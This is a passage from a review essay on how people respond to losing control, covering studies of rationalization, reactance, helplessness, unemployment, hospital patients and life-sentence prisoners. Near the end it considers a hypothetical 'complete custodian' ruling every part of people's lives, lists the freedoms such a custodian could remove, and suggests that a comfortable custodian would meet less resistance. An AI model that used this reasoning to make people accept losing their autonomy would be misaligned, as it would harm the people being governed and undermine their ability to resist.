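The explanation also differs from rationalization. A commuter who complained about a bus lane may later stop objecting. If she has noticed that the buses run on time, she has learned something true, but if she has decided without any such evidence that driving was never much fun, she is probably rationalizing. A survey of support for the bus lane would not distinguish the two cases.

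### Accepting a loss without becoming helpless

People who rationalize a loss stop resisting because they want the lost freedom less. Helpless people may still want it, but they stop because they expect nothing they do to bring it back. People can rationalize a loss without becoming depressed or losing confidence in what they can do elsewhere.

Suppose Ruth has decided that fixed shifts suit her, because her son likes knowing when she will be home. She no longer asks for swaps, but she applies for a promotion and argues with the council about the bus timetable. If the company brought swaps back, she would believe the announcement but might not bother to ask for a swap.

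The drivers who thought a law was certain became more favourable towards it within minutes, without first trying and failing to stop it. People who are told that a restriction is final, and believe it, may therefore skip the earlier stages of resistance and helplessness.

The host of the podcast You Are Not So Smart says in *YANSS 125* (2018) that rationalization lets people rebuild their lives after a divorce or a serious illness, when they might otherwise become depressed. That is plausible, but Laurin's experiments don't show it. They measured opinions about speed limits and phones, and did not follow people to see whether they stayed active and cheerful. A person could also rationalize one loss and be helpless about another.

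Rationalizing one restriction may also lead people to excuse unrelated problems. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010), in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, found that people who read that their country was hard to leave defended its system more strongly, even on matters unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women. One of the three experiments involved only 28 women, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System*, so the result needs repeating. If it is right, someone who accepts being stuck may stop noticing injustices that they could do something about. Such a person would be less likely to resist, even without being passive or depressed.

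Even people who are quick to resist may defend the system after losing control. Knight, Tobin and Hornsey (2014), in *From fighting the system to embracing it*, found this effect in people high in trait reactance. They suggest that such people badly want to feel in control again, and that believing the system is fair and orderly can restore that feeling.

### Rules that people went on resisting

Public opinion after real policies is less consistent than the experiments suggest. *Public support for standardised packaging and policy implementation* examined support for plain tobacco packets in eight European countries that had introduced them. Support rose on average, but the rise was statistically significant in only four countries, and support fell in two. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions*, which covers British measures such as lower speed limits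 and streets closed to cars, found that people were often unsettled at first and more accepting later, though not in every social group. Few of the studies it reviewed had much data from after the changes.

Some restrictions become less popular while they are in force. In five waves of surveys in Bosnia and Herzegovina, *Behavioral insights during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people came to see the official restrictions as less fair over time, although most never thought them exaggerated. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could also make people less willing to have a flu vaccine or take other precautions, an effect that figures on compliance with the mandate would not capture.

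Germany's restrictions on gas heating are another awkward case. Mother Jones (2026) reports that opponents called the law the "heating hammer" and treated it as a ban, despite its exemptions and subsidies. The anger contributed to a wider backlash against the government, and the next government has been trying to roll the law back.

Laurin's theory can accommodate the German case, because a law that the next government may repeal isn't absolute. It can also accommodate the Florida ban on phosphate detergents that Mazis studied. *Counterfinality* recounts that people smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties, so the ban was in force but not complete. Pandemic rules weren't absolute either, because they were temporary. But few laws in a democracy are complete, certain and permanent, so a supporter of the theory could nearly always find a reason why people resisted. Laurin and colleagues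 add that people's beliefs about a restriction may matter more than the facts. This is sensible, but it means researchers have to ask people how final they think a rule is before finding out whether they accept it. If researchers instead infer how final a rule seemed from whether people accepted it, no result can count against the theory.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, the period in which most of Laurin's work on this subject appeared. About half of the papers replicated, and the median effect, expressed as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. Small experiments with p-values near the significance cut-off deserve no more confidence than those results justify. The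 large preregistered experiments by Granulo and colleagues are more trustworthy, but they test a different claim, that resistance falls after a policy begins.

A large replication has also challenged research on cognitive dissonance, one of the traditions that Laurin drew on. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes this attempt to repeat a classic experiment in which students write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. Writing the essay changed their attitudes, but students who had a choice about writing it changed no more than students who had been told to. This is hard to explain if they were justifying their own decision.

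The losses in all these studies were also small, such as no longer being allowed to phone while driving. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize a restriction that was too sudden or abhorrent, for example if a government announced that the state would arrange all marriages from now on. They don't say where the limit lies. People might rationalize a loss more when it matters more to them, as frequent drivers seemed to, until the loss is so great that they can't believe any favorable account of it.

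Most of the restrictions also had a public benefit, such as safer roads or cleaner air. Granulo and colleagues think people accept rules because they come to notice the benefits. If so, people should keep objecting to a permanent rule that benefits nobody. But if they accept rules because they are stuck with them, they might come to defend even that one. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling people about a pointless restriction and varying only how final it is.

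## What happens when control is lost for weeks or months in daily life?

A laboratory session takes about an hour, but a student can live on a noisy corridor for a year, and someone who loses a job can be out of work for longer. Thoits reviewed the research on whether uncontrollable events make people give up or try harder, and found that most of it was experimental and the results were inconsistent. A few psychologists have looked for Wortman and Brehm's sequence in dormitories, among the unemployed and in hospitals, usually by comparing people who had lost control recently with people who had lost it earlier. The dormitory results fit the sequence best, though the students lost much less than people who are ill or out of work.

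### Long corridors

At the State University of New York at Stony Brook, 34 students shared a bathroom and a lounge in dormitories built around corridors, while only four or six shared them in dormitories built as suites. According to *Residential Group Size, Social Interaction, and Crowding*, students on the corridors found it stressful to deal with too many people, often at bad times or with people they disliked.

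Students who live on a corridor have less control over when they have company than students in suites. Suppose that every resident spends 5% of the day in the shared rooms, at times unrelated to anyone else's. A student who goes there hoping to be alone would find someone else 14% of the time in a suite of four, 23% of the time in a suite of six, and 82% of the time on a corridor of 34. Students in a suite can also agree on rules, such as no music after midnight, which is much harder to do with 33 other people, many of them near strangers.

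Corridor residents may also stay strangers for longer. *Effects of the Physical Environment on Social Support and the Stress Response* (Fleming, 1986) reviews earlier research and links buildings that give groups no space of their own to frequent unwanted contact and few friendships.

In 1978, the psychologists Andrew Baum, John Aiello and Lisa Calesnick tested whether this loss of control led first to reactance and then to helplessness. They compared students who had lived on long or short corridors for one, three or seven weeks. In the laboratory, the students played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could cooperate, compete or withdraw. Both players did fairly well if they cooperated, but each could gain at the other's expense by competing. In the first few weeks, students from long corridors tended to compete more than those from short corridors. After seven weeks, they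 were more likely to withdraw. The researchers interpreted the competition as reactance and the withdrawal as helplessness.

The dormitory is a good place to look for the sequence because students generally have little say in which kind of building they get, and few move out within seven weeks. The students in week seven should therefore be much the same sort of people as those in week one. Fleming's own study had a similar advantage because a housing authority had randomly assigned its 72 residents to apartments that either faced each other around a court or faced fields and businesses. Residents of the courts reported more support from their neighbours and were more satisfied with the neighbourhood. This shows that a building layout people did not choose can change how they get on with their neighbours, though it does not test the sequence.

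The game is weaker evidence, because beating a stranger, like scoring better on an unrelated puzzle, is at best an indirect sign of wanting control back. Withdrawing is also hard to interpret. In related experiments, corridor residents waiting in a laboratory sat further from a stranger and looked at the person less than suite residents did. If other people are the source of stress, avoiding them is a sensible way to regain some control. A student who keeps her door shut and eats at odd hours may have found a solution that works, whereas a helpless student would not look for one. To distinguish helplessness from an attempt to regain control, the researchers would have needed a task with no other people in it, or a real opportunity for residents to change life on the corridor.

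As in the puzzle experiments, students' reactions may depend on whether they blame a lasting cause or a temporary one. A student might complain about noise in the first week of term, but give up by November if she has decided that the building is always noisy. Baum and Robert Gatchel's 1981 paper, *Cognitive determinants of reaction to uncontrollable events*, treats people's explanations as a possible cause of both reactance and helplessness. If they are a cause, they must change before behaviour does. But a student who has already stopped complaining might decide that the problem is permanent to justify having stopped.

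### Losing a job

A job matters more to most people than a quiet bathroom, so the model predicts that losing one leads to stronger resistance at first and deeper helplessness later. *Behavioral and biochemical effects of job loss and unemployment stress* (Fleming, Baum and colleagues, 1984) compared employed people with people who had been out of work for up to four months. Those who had been unemployed longer did worse on a behavioural task and had more of the stress hormones epinephrine and norepinephrine in their urine.

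Two years later, Baum, Fleming and Reddy (1986), in *Unemployment stress*, again compared people at different times after they became unemployed. They also examined how people explained events, and concluded that people responded to losing control with reactance at first and with learned helplessness later.

The hormone levels are good evidence that unemployment is stressful, but they don't show which stage a person has reached, because the body releases both hormones in anger and in fear. The 1984 results also show no early improvement. The longer people had been out of work, the worse they performed and the higher their hormone levels were. If the people who had been unemployed longest had given up, they had not become calm. The conclusion that there were two stages therefore depends on the behaviour and explanations in the 1986 study.

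A much larger and more recent survey found no early resistance at all. Soral, Bukowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged unemployment is associated with control loss*, recruited 1,055 people in Poland through an online survey company. Of these, 748 were unemployed and 307 had jobs. The employed group was similar to the unemployed one in age, gender, education and place of residence. The questionnaire was so long that the researchers split it into two parts, and 854 people completed both:

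| Employment status | People who completed both parts |
|---|---|
| Employed | 249 |
| Unemployed for up to 3 months | 183 |
| Unemployed for 4 to 12 months | 189 |
| Unemployed for over 12 months | 233 |

Soral and colleagues looked for three shapes across these groups: a steady rise or fall, a single bend, and a more complicated curve. Wortman and Brehm's model predicts a bend, with the most effort among people who lost their jobs recently, while helplessness theory predicts a steady decline. The researchers reported the evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 for a steady trend means that the data are ten times more likely if the trend exists than if it doesn't, and a factor of 0.1 means that they are ten times more likely if it doesn't exist.

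| Measure | With longer unemployment | Bayes factor for a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one can no longer change one's life | Higher | Over 1,000 |
| Number of personal projects | Lower | Over 1,000 |
| Dealing with stress by withdrawing | Higher | 36 |
| Desire for control | Lower | 33 |
| Willingness to take part in protests | Lower | 27 |
| Irritation and similar emotions | No trend | 0.1 |
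| Approval of the social system | No trend | 0.08 |

The researchers found some support for a steady trend in 22 of their 30 analyses, although the support was weak in eight of those 22. Only two measures showed any sign of a curve, and both curved in the opposite direction to the one the model predicted. Desire for control and active coping with stress were lower among people who had been unemployed for a while, then partly recovered among those who had been unemployed longest. People out of work for over a year reported about as much active coping as people with jobs.

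Perhaps the early resistance had ended before most people in the first group answered. Soral and colleagues checked this by comparing employed people with those who had been unemployed for less than a month, and still found no sign of extra effort. Because this group was smaller, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Resistance might also begin before the job ends, when an employer announces redundancies and people can still argue, apply elsewhere or join a campaign. Research on the stress hormone cortisol suggests that the threat of unemployment can be more stressful than unemployment itself. A survey of unemployed people may also include some who left a job voluntarily or never had one and so, like Omar in the warehouse, had less freedom to lose.

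The more serious problem is that the survey hardly measured attempts to get a job. The questions on active coping were about stressful situations in general, and those on desire for control were about preferences, such as wanting a job with a lot of control. Someone sending 40 applications a week could score no higher on either measure than someone sending none. The survey gives good reason to doubt that recently unemployed people become more energetic and ambitious in general, but it provides much less evidence about how hard they try to regain what they have lost.

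Some of its other results are hard to explain with either theory. People who had been out of work longer were more likely to blame unemployment on governments and large corporations, and were more prejudiced against Jews and Ukrainians, but they were less willing to sign petitions, join boycotts or demonstrate. In Wortman and Brehm's model, hostility accompanies the early effort to regain control, whereas here it was greater among people who were less willing to act.

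The results also provide little support for the more hopeful possibilities that people rationalize their position or find new goals. The unemployed did not approve more of the social system, as they might have if they had rationalized their position, although few of them would have thought of unemployment as certain and permanent. According to Klinger's theory, people who give up one goal should eventually become interested in others, but the long-term unemployed listed fewer personal projects. The partial recovery in active coping fits the theory better, but the evidence for it was only moderate.

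Unemployment takes away money, social contact and status as well as control, so Soral and colleagues tested whether lower self-esteem or life satisfaction could account for the results. A loss of perceived control accounted for them more consistently, except for people's ability to carry out their plans, which was more closely linked to self-esteem and life satisfaction. But the researchers measured everything within a few weeks, so they couldn't tell which had changed first.

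### Good and bad patients

Hospitals decide when patients eat, what they wear and who may touch them. In 1979, the psychologist Shelley Taylor argued in *Hospital Patient Behavior* that patients respond to this loss of control in one of two ways. "Bad" patients complain and refuse to cooperate. Taylor thought many of them were showing reactance against a loss of freedom that seemed arbitrary to them. "Good" patients are quiet and do as the staff ask, but Taylor thought some of them were anxious or depressed and had become helpless.

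Taylor argued that both reactance and helplessness could damage a patient's health, partly because of how staff respond. If a patient complains about everything, nurses may stop taking his complaints seriously, including those about pain that matters. A helpless patient may not mention her pain at all, and the staff may be pleased with how well she is settling in. Bowlby and Robertson had seen hospital staff make the same mistake with young children. Taylor recommended giving patients more information and a more active part in their treatment.

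Taylor's account is mainly about which patients respond in which way, and under what circumstances. It does not require the same patient to be "bad" first and "good" later. In 1982, Charles Raps, Christopher Peterson, Martin Seligman and colleagues tested the effect of time by comparing patients who had been in hospital for one, three or nine weeks. Those who had been there longer did worse at solving problems and reported more symptoms of depression, as helplessness theory predicts.

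But a person who is still in hospital after nine weeks is usually sicker than one who has just arrived. Pain, drugs and bad sleep all make it harder to solve problems, and serious illness is depressing even for someone who controls everything else. Choosing patients with similar diagnoses would only partly solve this problem, because two people with the same disease can recover at very different rates. Hospital routine could also dull the mind without making anyone feel helpless, since most people would probably be slow at puzzles after two months in bed with little to do.

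A better test would change how much control patients have, but not their illness or the rest of their routine. One ward might let patients choose their mealtimes and explain each treatment to them, while a similar ward carried on as before. If patients on the first ward stayed better at solving problems, illness could not be the whole explanation, and there would be some direct evidence for Taylor's remedy.

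Quiet patients may not be helpless either. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interviews with patients, distinguishes five responses: agreeing, conforming, resisting, resigning and moving on. Patients were more likely to see the restrictions as justified if they thought that hospital was the only way to keep them safe, or if they trusted the staff. One patient said he often disagreed with his doctor but trusted the doctor completely, because they could always find a solution. Other patients followed the rules without accepting their situation.

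Among patients who agree, conform or resign, only the resigned ones resemble helpless patients. A patient who conforms may be doing so deliberately and start demanding things again as soon as it is safe, while one who agrees may never have felt that he lost anything important. A nurse could easily put all three into one group because none of them causes trouble.

### Who is left in the sample

Nearly all of this research is cross-sectional, meaning that it compares different people at one time. If people leave the situation at different rates, such a comparison can appear to show change over time even when no individual has changed.

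Imagine 1,000 people who lose their jobs on the same day. Half of them are determined. They each send 20 applications a month and have a 30% chance of finding work each month. The other half send four applications a month and have a 5% chance. Nobody ever changes how hard they try, but the average still falls among those who remain unemployed:

| Months since losing the job | Determined people still unemployed | Others still unemployed | Average applications a month |
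|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 12 |
| 3 | 172 | 429 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 59 | 368 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 7 | 270 | 4.4 |

Suppose that people with jobs send an average of one application a month, people who have just lost their jobs send 12, and people who have been unemployed for a year send 4.4. The rise is real, but it doesn't require reactance, because anyone who has lost a job has an obvious reason to apply for another. In this example, the fall is due entirely to determined people finding work and leaving the unemployed group. A researcher who compared the three averages could mistake the pattern for reactance followed by helplessness.

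Selection can also hide early resistance. In the example, about two thirds of the determined people find jobs within three months, so a survey of people unemployed for up to three months would miss many of those who tried hardest. Soral and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour helplessness theory for this reason. A little of this selection happened during the survey itself, when eight participants changed employment status between the two parts of the questionnaire and the researchers removed them from the analysis.

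There is good evidence that people who stay unemployed differ, even before they lose their jobs, from those who find work again. Using a German survey in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly, Infurna (2016) found that those who had felt less in control before becoming unemployed were more likely to remain unemployed over the next 12 months. So some of the long-term unemployed in Poland may have felt powerless while they were still working. According to Stolove, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2017), people with physical or psychological problems are also more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to find new ones.

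Selection also affects who stays in hospital. Patients who recover go home, and staff may be glad to discharge those who complain most. If so, the patients still there after nine weeks would be sicker and quieter than average, even if nobody's behaviour had changed since the first day.

Selection probably doesn't explain everything. Infurna also found that people whose sense of control fell more steeply around the time they lost their jobs were more likely to stay unemployed, and were less satisfied with their lives for up to five years. This is a change within the same people, so it can't come entirely from differences that existed beforehand. They may have lost hope and searched less. Or they may have had poor prospects already, perhaps because their industry was disappearing, and understood this sooner than others.

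Pessimism may also become more accurate with time. Stolove and colleagues note that employers may find applicants less desirable the longer they have been out of work. A person who sends fewer applications after a year may therefore be responding sensibly to worse odds. Nobody can be sure that a particular person's job search would succeed, whereas an experimenter who sets a solvable task knows that it can be solved.

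Similar doubts affect research on whether unemployment harms mental health in general. Diette reports that two meta-analyses found substantially poorer psychological well-being among unemployed people, even after controlling for many other influences. According to Diette, however, whether job loss was the cause remained largely unresolved.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly lets researchers compare each person with their earlier self. In *Out of Work, Out of Spirit*, Mlynek, Mühlböck and Steiber (2025) interviewed young adults at the start of a period of unemployment and again later to study their motivation to work. Two interviews can show a decline in motivation, but detecting a rise followed by a fall takes at least three. Ideally, the first would take place before people knew they might lose their jobs. Otherwise, researchers would have no normal level of effort for comparison and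 could mistake someone already fighting the threat for a naturally energetic person.

Studying factory closures would make the comparison even fairer, because a closure puts energetic and discouraged workers out of work together. But the energetic workers would still tend to find new jobs first, and if one of them finds work after three months, researchers cannot find out whether she would have given up after six. Studying prisoners avoids part of this problem, because most of them cannot get out simply by trying harder.

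## What happens to people held in custody for years?

Prison is the closest well-studied case of people living for years under an organisation that both provides for them and rules them. Haney (2001) reports in *The Psychological Impact of Incarceration* that American prisoners often cannot choose when they get up, what they eat or who shares their cell, which may be about the size of a king-size bed. The sociologist Erving Goffman classed prisons as total institutions. *Total institutions*, by Jones and Fowles, gives his definition of these as places where many people in similar circumstances live and work together, cut off from the rest of society, and follow a routine that officials run. Other examples are mental hospitals, army barracks, boarding schools and monasteries.

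Most people who have spent 10 or 20 years in prison don't seem to be exceptionally helpless. They should be if a continuing loss of control usually ends in helplessness, as Wortman and Brehm's model predicts.

### Life sentences from a young age

Crewe, Hulley and Wright, in *Swimming with the Tide*, interviewed 125 men and 21 women serving life sentences for murder in England and Wales. All had been 25 or younger when a court sentenced them, and all had to serve at least 15 years before they could hope for release. The researchers compared people at three stages:

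| Stage | Time served | Average age at interview | Average minimum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Less than 4 years | 22 | 21.6 years |
| Middle | Within 2 years of the halfway point of the minimum term | 30 | 19.3 years |
| Late | From 2 years before the end of the minimum term | 46 | 18.7 years |

Prisoners early in their sentences were typically shocked and angry, and many tried to deny what had happened. They often faced as many years in prison as they had been alive, and they coped by not thinking about it and taking each day as it came. When the interviewers asked how much control they had, most said almost none, and one man said that nobody had any control without a set of keys.

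People further into their sentences still pointed out that officers told them when to eat and when to go back to their cells. But they could also list things they did control, such as their education, their fitness and how they reacted to provocation. One man organised his year around the gym, building muscle in winter and losing fat in summer, and cooked high-protein meals with others who trained. Many studied or became religious, and some wanted to help younger people avoid their mistakes.

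This change from anger to acceptance looks a little like the 1975 sequence, but the prisoners' sense of control rose when it should have fallen under the model. They felt least in control when they were angriest, and more in control after they had stopped fighting the sentence. Crewe and colleagues describe the early-stage prisoners as agitated but largely passive in their daily lives. So anger and something like helplessness occurred together at the start, and much of the passivity later faded.

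New prisoners may have judged their control by their freedom to leave, while those further into their sentences may have given up on leaving soon and judged it by their freedom to make decisions inside. The second group could have come to expect almost no control over their sentence but more control over everything else. A questionnaire that asked only how much control they had "over their lives" would not separate these two kinds of control.

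Acceptance usually took several years. Prisoners with an appeal under way could put off facing the time ahead, and others came to terms with it only when friends outside got married and moved on. One man had been in prison for five years when he suddenly couldn't breathe while playing a computer game, and realised how alone he was. Some prisoners adjusted sooner, and one who had served three years of a 29-year minimum already called prison home. In Laurin's experiments, by contrast, students warmed within minutes to a speed limit that was certain to take effect.

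These findings come from comparing different people and asking them to remember. People who have learned to cope may exaggerate how bad the beginning was, although later-stage prisoners' memories matched what early-stage prisoners were saying at the time. A more serious problem is that the study missed many of those who coped worst. When it began, 818 people in prison met its criteria, and the authorities had at some point moved 191 people who met them to secure psychiatric hospitals. Crewe and colleagues accept that they can explain only how people cope when they manage to.

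People in the late-stage group had served about 25 years on average, some six years more than their average minimum term. Those most ready for release had presumably gone home, so those who remained could be doing worse than average. But anyone who wants parole has to show that they have changed, and after years of practice they may also describe themselves that way to an interviewer.

The researchers also surveyed 313 prisoners. *Experiencing long term imprisonment from young adulthood* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2019) reports that people further into their sentences generally rated their problems as less severe, though few of the individual differences were statistically significant. *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment* (Hulley, Crewe and Wright, 2015) found that men at different stages of their sentences considered largely the same problems most and least severe.

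### Following the same prisoners

In *Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates*, Zamble and Porporino (1988) avoided some of these difficulties by interviewing the same 133 men in Ontario more than once over the first 16 months of their terms. Many were severely distressed at first, but few developed lasting emotional problems. They didn't get better at coping with problems either. Zamble and Porporino concluded that prison freezes people's behaviour and development, a much bleaker finding than the personal growth that many English prisoners described. Sixteen months may be too short to see such growth, or people may overestimate how much they have grown.

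Zamble (1992), in *Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates*, followed 25 long-term prisoners for more than seven years and found no sign of general deterioration. By the end, the men spent more time working and less time socialising with other prisoners, received more visits, and were less bored and less unhappy. But they did not find prison life any more desirable or rewarding, and they reported just as many problems.

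The men were working more and felt better, but they liked their lives no better than before. This is hard to explain as either helplessness or rationalization. Helpless people should have been working less, and people who had talked themselves into liking prison should have rated it more highly. The sample was tiny, but the result agrees with several earlier studies that Crewe and colleagues cite. One of these, *Long-Term Incarceration Impacts and Characteristics of Long-Term Offenders* (MacKenzie and Goodstein, 1985), found no general harm to things like self-esteem or thinking ability.

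Some prisoners do worse. Porporino (1991), in *Differences in Response to Long-Term Imprisonment*, surveyed Canadians serving life sentences and measured their hostility to the law, the police and the courts. Among those in their first four years, the more hostile prisoners tended to be angrier (a correlation of 0.36). Among those who had served at least eight years, the more hostile prisoners tended to be more bored (0.46) and depressed (0.29), and found it harder to go to work each day (0.39).

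This is the closest thing in the prison research to reactance followed by helplessness. However, the angry and the apathetic were different people, and each of the two groups had only about 50 members. Hostility was also somewhat less common among those who had served longer, so the people still hostile after eight years may have been the few who had never adapted. In that case, their apathy is weak evidence of what usually becomes of angry newcomers.

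Averages can also hide the worst outcomes. In the 1980s, people serving life sentences made up about 15% of Canada's federal prisoners but 23% of those who killed themselves.

Longer records are becoming available. *Predictors of misconduct between and within adults serving long-term sentences* (2026) examines rule-breaking among 1,125 adults over 16 years. Records like these can show when a prisoner stops breaking rules, but not whether he stopped because he had given up or because he wanted parole.

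### Resistance over small freedoms

People who have accepted a life sentence may still fight about smaller things. In *Observation-induced reactance in a prison* (1981), men in an American federal prison watched a video of a staff meeting. In one version, a manager pressured an inmate to join group therapy. Compared with men who saw the same meeting without the pressure, men who saw this version wanted more choice about therapy for themselves and thought less of the therapy. So people who had already lost most of their freedom reacted when someone threatened one of the few choices they had left, even though the threat was to another prisoner.

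The experimenter also asked the men to do a boring task, expecting those who had seen the pressure to refuse more often as a way of asserting themselves. Almost nobody in either group agreed, so the test could not reveal a difference between them.

In the English study, new prisoners who broke the rules did so mainly to make life easier, rather than to regain freedom, because they had very little and missed their families. Most prisoners further into their sentences obeyed the rules because they wanted to get out as soon as possible, including many who thought their conviction or sentence was unjust.

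MacKenzie, Goodstein and Blouin (1987), in *Personal Control and Prisoner Adjustment*, tested the importance of control more directly in five prisons. They measured how much control inmates generally expected in life, how much they thought they had in prison, and how much the prison allowed. These measures were strongly related to how well inmates adjusted, including how stressed they were and how often they broke rules. The researchers found no support for an earlier theory that adjustment depends on the fit between the person and the prison.

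This is awkward for Wortman and Brehm's model, which also depends on a mismatch, in this case between expected and actual control. But a survey of people already in prison might miss the effect, because many of them would have lowered their expectations before they were surveyed.

### Goffman's ways of adapting

Goffman thought inmates of total institutions responded in several ways, and that one person could use different ones at different times. Goffman (1961), in *On the Characteristics of Total Institutions*, described four:

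- In situational withdrawal, the inmate stops paying attention to almost everything except what is happening immediately around him.
- An inmate who takes the intransigent line openly refuses to cooperate with staff.
- In colonization, the inmate treats the institution as home and builds a fairly contented life out of what it provides.
- In conversion, he adopts the staff's view of him and tries to be the perfect inmate.

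Intransigence resembles reactance, and Goffman thought it was usually an early phase. Withdrawal resembles helplessness, but it is only one of the responses that can follow intransigence. Conversion is closer to rationalization, because the inmate adopts the institution's views. Goffman believed that most inmates "play it cool", combining several approaches to give themselves the best chance of getting out unharmed.

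The English prisoners who had served longest don't fit fully into any of the four. They made a home in prison, as colonizers do, but many still resented being there. They used the gym and classrooms for their own purposes without adopting the official view of their sentences. Crewe and colleagues distinguish this acceptance from capitulation, because the prisoners stopped fighting what they couldn't change but didn't persuade themselves that it was right.

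### Giving up a goal, or changing oneself

Someone who stops fighting a prison sentence may be going through goal disengagement, which means no longer trying for a goal that can't be reached and, ideally, no longer wanting it. This can free effort for something else, as when a man drops a hopeless appeal and starts a degree. A helpless man would also drop the appeal but probably wouldn't start the degree. In Klinger's theory, people are often depressed while they let go of a goal, so the two men could look much the same for a few months.

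Most of the English prisoners had only partly disengaged. They had given up on leaving soon but still wanted to leave eventually and planned for it.

Rothbaum and colleagues suggested another possibility. They called changing the world to suit oneself primary control, and changing oneself to suit the world secondary control. People usually try the first, they thought, and turn to the second when it fails. They described four forms of secondary control:

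- People expect the worst so that nothing disappoints them.
- They rely on luck, and save their effort for situations where luck decides the outcome.
- They identify with someone more powerful, such as a leader or a god, and feel they share in that power.
- They look for a meaning in what has happened that lets them accept it.

Several English prisoners combined the last two. One man, a year into his sentence, believed that God never gave people more than they could bear, and said he would struggle to get through the sentence without believing there was a reason for it.

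Rothbaum and colleagues argued that secondary control can look like giving up but differs from it in the effort people put in. They cited a 1971 experiment by Mettee as evidence. People failed at a task, succeeded at one, and then had a chance to change their correct answers. Those who expected an interview that would probably confirm the earlier failure changed more of these answers than those who expected no further feedback. When the interview was certain to confirm the failure, people left their answers alone, perhaps because they had no hopes left to protect. The people who spoiled their own results to avoid disappointment were still trying to influence what happened to them.

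This theory makes it too easy to interpret almost any passivity as a form of control. A man who lies on his bed all day might be protecting himself from disappointment, or he might just be depressed. To tell which, someone would have to look for signs of effort, such as avoiding only the things that might raise his hopes.

| | Effort to regain the lost freedom | Effort at other things | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
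| Helplessness | Little, even when it could work | Often reduced too | Often low |
| Goal disengagement | Little or none | Rises if the person finds new goals | Often low at first, then better |
| Secondary control | Little | Goes into adjusting, predicting or finding meaning | Steadier, with fewer highs and lows |

One comparison of prisoners fits the idea of a shift towards changing oneself. In *Effect of time in prison on prisoners’ use of coping strategies*, longer-term prisoners more often tried to manage their feelings, while shorter-term prisoners more often tried to solve the problem. But a man who will be out in six months has more problems he can solve, such as finding somewhere to live, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's way of coping had changed.

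### Dependence on the institution

Haney is more pessimistic about what happens to people who adapt. He describes institutionalization, in which the routines of prison gradually become habits. Prisoners first resist having officials decide everything, then get used to it, and sometimes come to rely on it. In rare cases, he says, they lose the ability to start anything on their own and become extremely uncomfortable if they regain their freedom. He adds that the psychological effects of prison are often reversible.

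Dependence differs from learned helplessness, although both make people passive. A helpless person thinks that acting won't work, while a dependent person may never consider whether it would, because someone else has always decided for him. He could be content and work hard at whatever is on the timetable. His difficulty might only show on his first free morning, when nobody tells him what to do. According to Haney, most people who become institutionalized don't notice it happening, so asking prisoners about it may not reveal it.

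For the same reason, Haney's account and the more hopeful findings could both be true of the same people. Zamble measured mood, health and how the men spent their time, none of which would show whether they could still organise their lives outside prison. Crewe and colleagues suspect that many of their interviewees had become "over-adapted", so withdrawn and so careful to control their emotions that life after release might be harder. Haney, though, was reviewing the effects of American prisons that had become harsher and more crowded, and he gives no figures for how many people become dependent, so we can't tell whether dependence is a common or an occasional result of long custody.

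Age could affect how people adapt to custody. Haney thinks some young people become institutionalized faster because they have not yet learned to expect control over their own lives, which fits the 1975 model. But Jarman, in *Life imprisonment in mature adulthood*, found that men convicted later in life adapted to prison more quickly and pragmatically than the younger people in earlier research. Perhaps adults have more practice at putting up with things they can't change. People may also adapt quickly without becoming dependent, and a man who has run his own life for 30 years may be less likely to forget how.

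The evidence so far suggests that most people who stay in ordinary prisons through a long sentence stop fighting it and become more active in other ways, rather than becoming helpless. A minority of unknown size become apathetic, seriously ill or dependent.

### What prison leaves open

The people who adapted well did so with things that prison had not taken from them. A complete custodian, meaning one that provides for people and has the final say over every part of their lives, could take these too:

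- Small daily choices. Much of what the English prisoners did with their time depended on choosing when to train, what to study and how to arrange a cell. Haney recommends that prisons deliberately give people more chances to use their initiative.
- Other prisoners. The man who planned his year around the gym did it with friends. Prisoners can also complain together and occasionally riot. Haney's review of long-term solitary confinement, where people lose most of this company, lists rage and attacks on staff as well as lethargy, helplessness and depression.
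- Appeals. A court can overrule the people who run a prison. An appeal may delay acceptance, but it also gives a prisoner some reason to think that action could work.
- A release date. Many prisoners divided their sentences into five-year blocks, or celebrated having fewer than ten years left. Even those past their minimum term could hope for parole. Crewe and colleagues left out the roughly 60 people in England and Wales whom the courts had sentenced to die in prison, because having no prospect of release makes prison a very different experience.
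- A world outside. Visitors bring news and affection, and a prisoner can plan a life in a place the prison doesn't run.

Nobody knows which of these matters most, because studies rarely vary one while holding the others constant. Solitary confinement removes company, activity and most choices at the same time.

Prison is also worse than custody needs to be. In the English survey, the men's three most severe problems were missing somebody, worrying about people outside, and feeling that they were losing the best years of their lives. Having to follow other people's rules ranked fourth for the men but first for the women. A custodian that let people live comfortably with their families would remove much of what makes prison painful, and might meet less resistance.

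Guilt is another difference. Many of the English prisoners came to accept their sentences partly by accepting that they had killed someone. One man said his whole view of his sentence changed when he began to think about the victim's parents and siblings. People who had done nothing wrong would not have this reason to accept losing their freedom, though the prisoners who thought their convictions unjust mostly obeyed too.

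## What changes when a whole population loses control together?

The students in the puzzle experiments failed alone, and a student with a useless button could not compare notes with the others or organise them. People who live under the same ruler can do both, so their expectations of control depend on what they think the group can do as well as what each person can do alone. One citizen among ten million may be sure that nothing she does will remove a dictator, and still think that a large enough crowd could. Ruth has no influence over the warehouse's rule on shift swaps, but if all her colleagues refused to work until it changed, the company would probably listen.

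The evidence about whole populations losing control comes from experiments on how people who lack power feel about groups and rulers, and from the history of revolts. Nobody seems to have followed a whole population from resistance to helplessness while measuring what people expected.

### Turning to the group

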